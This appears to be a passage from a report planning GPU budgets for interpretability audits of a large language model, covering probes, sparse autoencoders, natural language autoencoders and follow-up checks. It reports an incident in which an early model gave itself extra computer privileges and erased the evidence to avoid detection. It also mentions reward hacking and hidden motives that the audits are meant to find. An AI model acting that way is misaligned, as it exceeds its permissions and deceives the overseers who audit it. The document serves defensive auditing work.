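
*Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti et al., 2024) provides some direct evidence on how much neighbouring layers share. It measured the angles between activations at different layers, grouped similar layers, and trained one SAE per group. In three Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, this saved 43% to 54% of the compute and left about 1.5 percentage points more of the variation unexplained. Shared SAEs also beat smaller ones at every layer for the same compute. Running each model on the shared SAEs' reconstructions raised its prediction loss by about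 6%, compared with 7% to 8% for the smaller SAEs.

A planner should treat each dictionary as a partial sample of its layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares nine SAEs that differ only in their random starting points. About 35% of the features appeared in only one of the nine.

Evenly spaced layers can also miss an effect confined to a narrow range of depths. *Gathered, Not Admitted* tests at which depths in gemma-4-31B-it an intervention on hidden information has an interpretable effect. At depths up to 0.55 the effect was absent or unstable, and above 0.60 the model's accuracy collapsed. Only one tested layer, at 0.60, gave a clear result. A lab that sampled depths of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would have missed it.

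Tools also differ greatly in how much compute they need. *Multi-type Sensor Placement for PDE-based Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) points out that repeatedly adding the sensor that helps most can do arbitrarily badly when sensors differ in cost. Suppose a lab has 3,000 GPU-hours. An NLA that finds 30 planted problems would use all of them, while six probes that find ten different problems each would find 60 and use only 300 GPU-hours in total. Ranking tools by problems found per GPU-hour fixes this case but can fail in others. For example, a probe that finds one problem in one GPU-hour would rank ahead of the NLA and leave 2,999 GPU-hours, one too few to train the NLA. A lab should draw up one plan using each ranking and keep the plan that finds more problems.

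### A plan for a 60-layer model

This plan is for the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model from earlier sections. It converts compute into time at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per GPU-hour, the rate Goodfire achieved in its harvest from Kimi K2. The total of 40,000 GPU-hours is invented and equals about 0.25% of the model's pretraining compute.

| Line | GPU-hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Probes at all 60 layers and 20 checkpoints | 500 | Calculated, with room for repeats |
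| Tests for choosing layers | 1,000 | Mostly calculated |
| Dictionaries at three depths | 9,500 | Calculated; the number of depths is judgement |
| Two updates of those dictionaries | 2,500 | Calculated; the number of updates is judgement |
| Labelling features | 500 | Calculated; the share to label is judgement |
| NLAs at two depths | 6,000 | Scaled up from a smaller model, then doubled |
| NLA explanations for 40,000 transcripts | 3,500 | Calculated from an assumed speed |
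| Audits and follow-up checks | 8,500 | Judgement |
| Reserve for incidents | 8,000 | Judgement |

**Pretraining.** Probes take so little compute that the lab need not choose between layers or checkpoints. Running 2,000 labelled texts through 20 checkpoints takes 7 GPU-hours, and running 100,000 labelled exchanges through the final model takes 35. The plan puts no checkpoints in the first 1% of pretraining, when most features have yet to form. To combine layers, the lab can average their probes' scores, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with six layers. Their rule was to drop any layer whose probe had barely learned its training data, but no layer met that condition. The rule uses only training data, so it cannot tune the result to the test data.

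**The end of pretraining.** The Jacobian lens takes about 750 GPU-hours for all 60 layers. Measuring the angles between layers on 10 million tokens, as Ghilardi and colleagues did, takes about four more GPU-hours. The rest of that budget line goes to steering trials. The lab then trains a million-feature dictionary at each of three depths, using 3,000 GPU-hours per dictionary. Replaying stored activations reduces the compute needed to collect them from 3,500 GPU-hours to about 440, if the published rule extends to dictionaries this wide.

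The SAE dictionaries have the weakest evidence of any large item in the budget. SAEs rarely improved audits in AuditBench or in the reward-model game. The plan includes them because they can suggest questions nobody has thought to ask and show what changes between stages of development. A lab should cut this item first, and move its compute to audits, if its own tests on planted problems show no benefit.

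The lab updates its dictionaries after fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning, on a billion tokens each time, because base-model dictionaries can miss what later training adds. It also uses probes to monitor for reward hacking during the reinforcement learning run.

The NLA figure starts from the 576 GPU-hours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed for the second stage of training on Gemma-3-27B. Scaling by model size gives about 1,500 GPU-hours, which the lab doubles to cover the warm start and failed runs. The lab trains both NLAs on an early post-training snapshot, one near the middle layer and the other about two-thirds of the way through the layers, because only the midpoint NLA revealed the motive in Haiku 3.5. It then reuses them on later checkpoints as long as they still reconstruct the activations well.

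More training does not always produce a more useful NLA. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps. Results on every test improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing a secret word but got worse at revealing when a book was written, even though reconstruction continued to improve. A lab should save copies of the NLA during training and choose between them by testing them on planted problems.

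Bazzani and Mossing also built an NLA that takes activations from 28 layers at once. It was more sensitive than the standard version to concepts injected at an early layer, and about as good or better on the other tests. This could make the choice of layer less risky. But the NLA still learns to reconstruct activations from only one layer, so training may not reward it for mentioning what the others contain. Nobody has reported the same test on a frontier model.

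**Before release.** NLAs run only on transcripts that a probe or another monitor has flagged, plus 2,000 chosen at random from the 40,000 to show what the flags miss. Generating text is slow, so the plan assumes NLAs run at a tenth of the harvest's efficiency. At that rate, explaining 50 tokens in one transcript takes about five minutes on one GPU.

Sampling 50 tokens leaves nearly all of a long transcript unread. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a window of tokens and explaining the average. With 64-token windows, covering a 10,000-token transcript takes 157 explanations, about three times the compute of the 50-token sample. In their tests, averaging made a secret word harder to recover, because the word was mostly visible at one point in the conversation. Averaging also made a fabricated answer easier to recognise, until the window grew longer than the fabricated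 passage. A lab could use averaged windows to find suspicious passages and then explain single tokens within them.

The explanations need checking, because a convincing explanation is weak evidence that each claim in it is true. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a scoring model ranked the true account of an activation above an account of another activation in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a fluent version of the same account with one to four false claims, the model ranked the true account higher only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

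This is why the line for audits and follow-up checks is larger than you would expect from the lines for training and running the NLAs. It covers changing prompts, steering, searching training data and repeating investigations. Audits begin with scaffolded prompting, which beat the internal tools in AuditBench. Each of four risk domains gets at least 1,000 GPU-hours from this line. The evidence supports a minimum, but the figure of 1,000 is a guess.

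**Deployment.** Running probes on all traffic adds almost no compute. The model that checks their flags uses more as traffic grows, so its compute belongs in the cost of serving customers. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe followed by a classifier resisted attacks better than their small classifier alone, with a hundredth of the compute.

**Incidents.** The reserve could cover an NLA at a new layer (3,000 GPU-hours) and explanations for 20,000 more transcripts (1,750), leaving more than 3,000 GPU-hours for checks. Bazzani and Mossing describe the kind of incident the reserve is for, in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. NLA text described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

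The plan leaves out staff time, which may run short before the GPU-hours do, and long-term research, which needs its own budget.

### With a tenth of the budget, or without the training data

A lab with 4,000 GPU-hours cannot divide every line of the budget by ten, because an NLA given a tenth of the compute is no use. The table assumes the same 70-billion-parameter model throughout, and most lines would need fewer GPU-hours for a much smaller model.

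| Line | Full plan | A tenth of the budget | No training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 500 | 200 | 500 |
| Tests for choosing layers | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Dictionaries, updates and labels | 12,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Training NLAs | 6,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| NLA explanations | 3,500 | 400 | 3,500 |
| Audits and follow-up checks | 8,500 | 2,400 | 15,000 |
| Reserve | 8,000 | 800 | 8,000 |

The small lab drops its dictionaries and does not train an NLA, because a single one would use three-quarters of its budget and leave little for checking the output. It keeps almost all of its probe work and spends most of its money on prompting and data search. The lab could run the Jacobian lens on 250 prompts instead of a thousand, though the results would be noisier.

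The lab can still use an NLA if its model is a fine-tuned version of an open model that already has one. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this because training a new NLA for each copy would take more compute than the audit. It applied existing NLAs, unchanged, to models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word. When three versions of one base model read identical text, the NLA gave a different answer for each, so its answers did not come from the text alone. These models were only lightly fine-tuned, and a lab that trains its model more heavily should first check how well the NLA reconstructs its activations. If no public NLA exists, the 400 GPU-hours go to audits.

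After an incident, the small reserve is enough to rerun the transcripts, train a probe on them and ask the model questions, provided the lab has kept the transcripts and that version of the model. Building a new tool would take more compute than the reserve holds.

NLAs are more valuable to a lab that has a model's weights but not its training data, such as one building on another company's open model. In Anthropic's reward-model game, agents without an NLA rarely found the motive unless they could search the training data. Dictionaries are less valuable to such a lab, because an SAE trained on generic text did not help those agents.

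This lab therefore moves the dictionary money to two more NLAs and to longer audits. It places the extra NLAs at depths far from the others, because it cannot use documents in the training data to work out which layer to read. The choice of four NLAs is a judgement. Before paying for the third and fourth, the lab should try the first two on planted problems and compare them with the 28-layer version, which might cover the same depths for less. The lab also cannot confirm a finding in the most direct way, by locating the training examples that caused the behaviour, so it has to spend more of its audit money on steering and on repeating tests with altered prompts.
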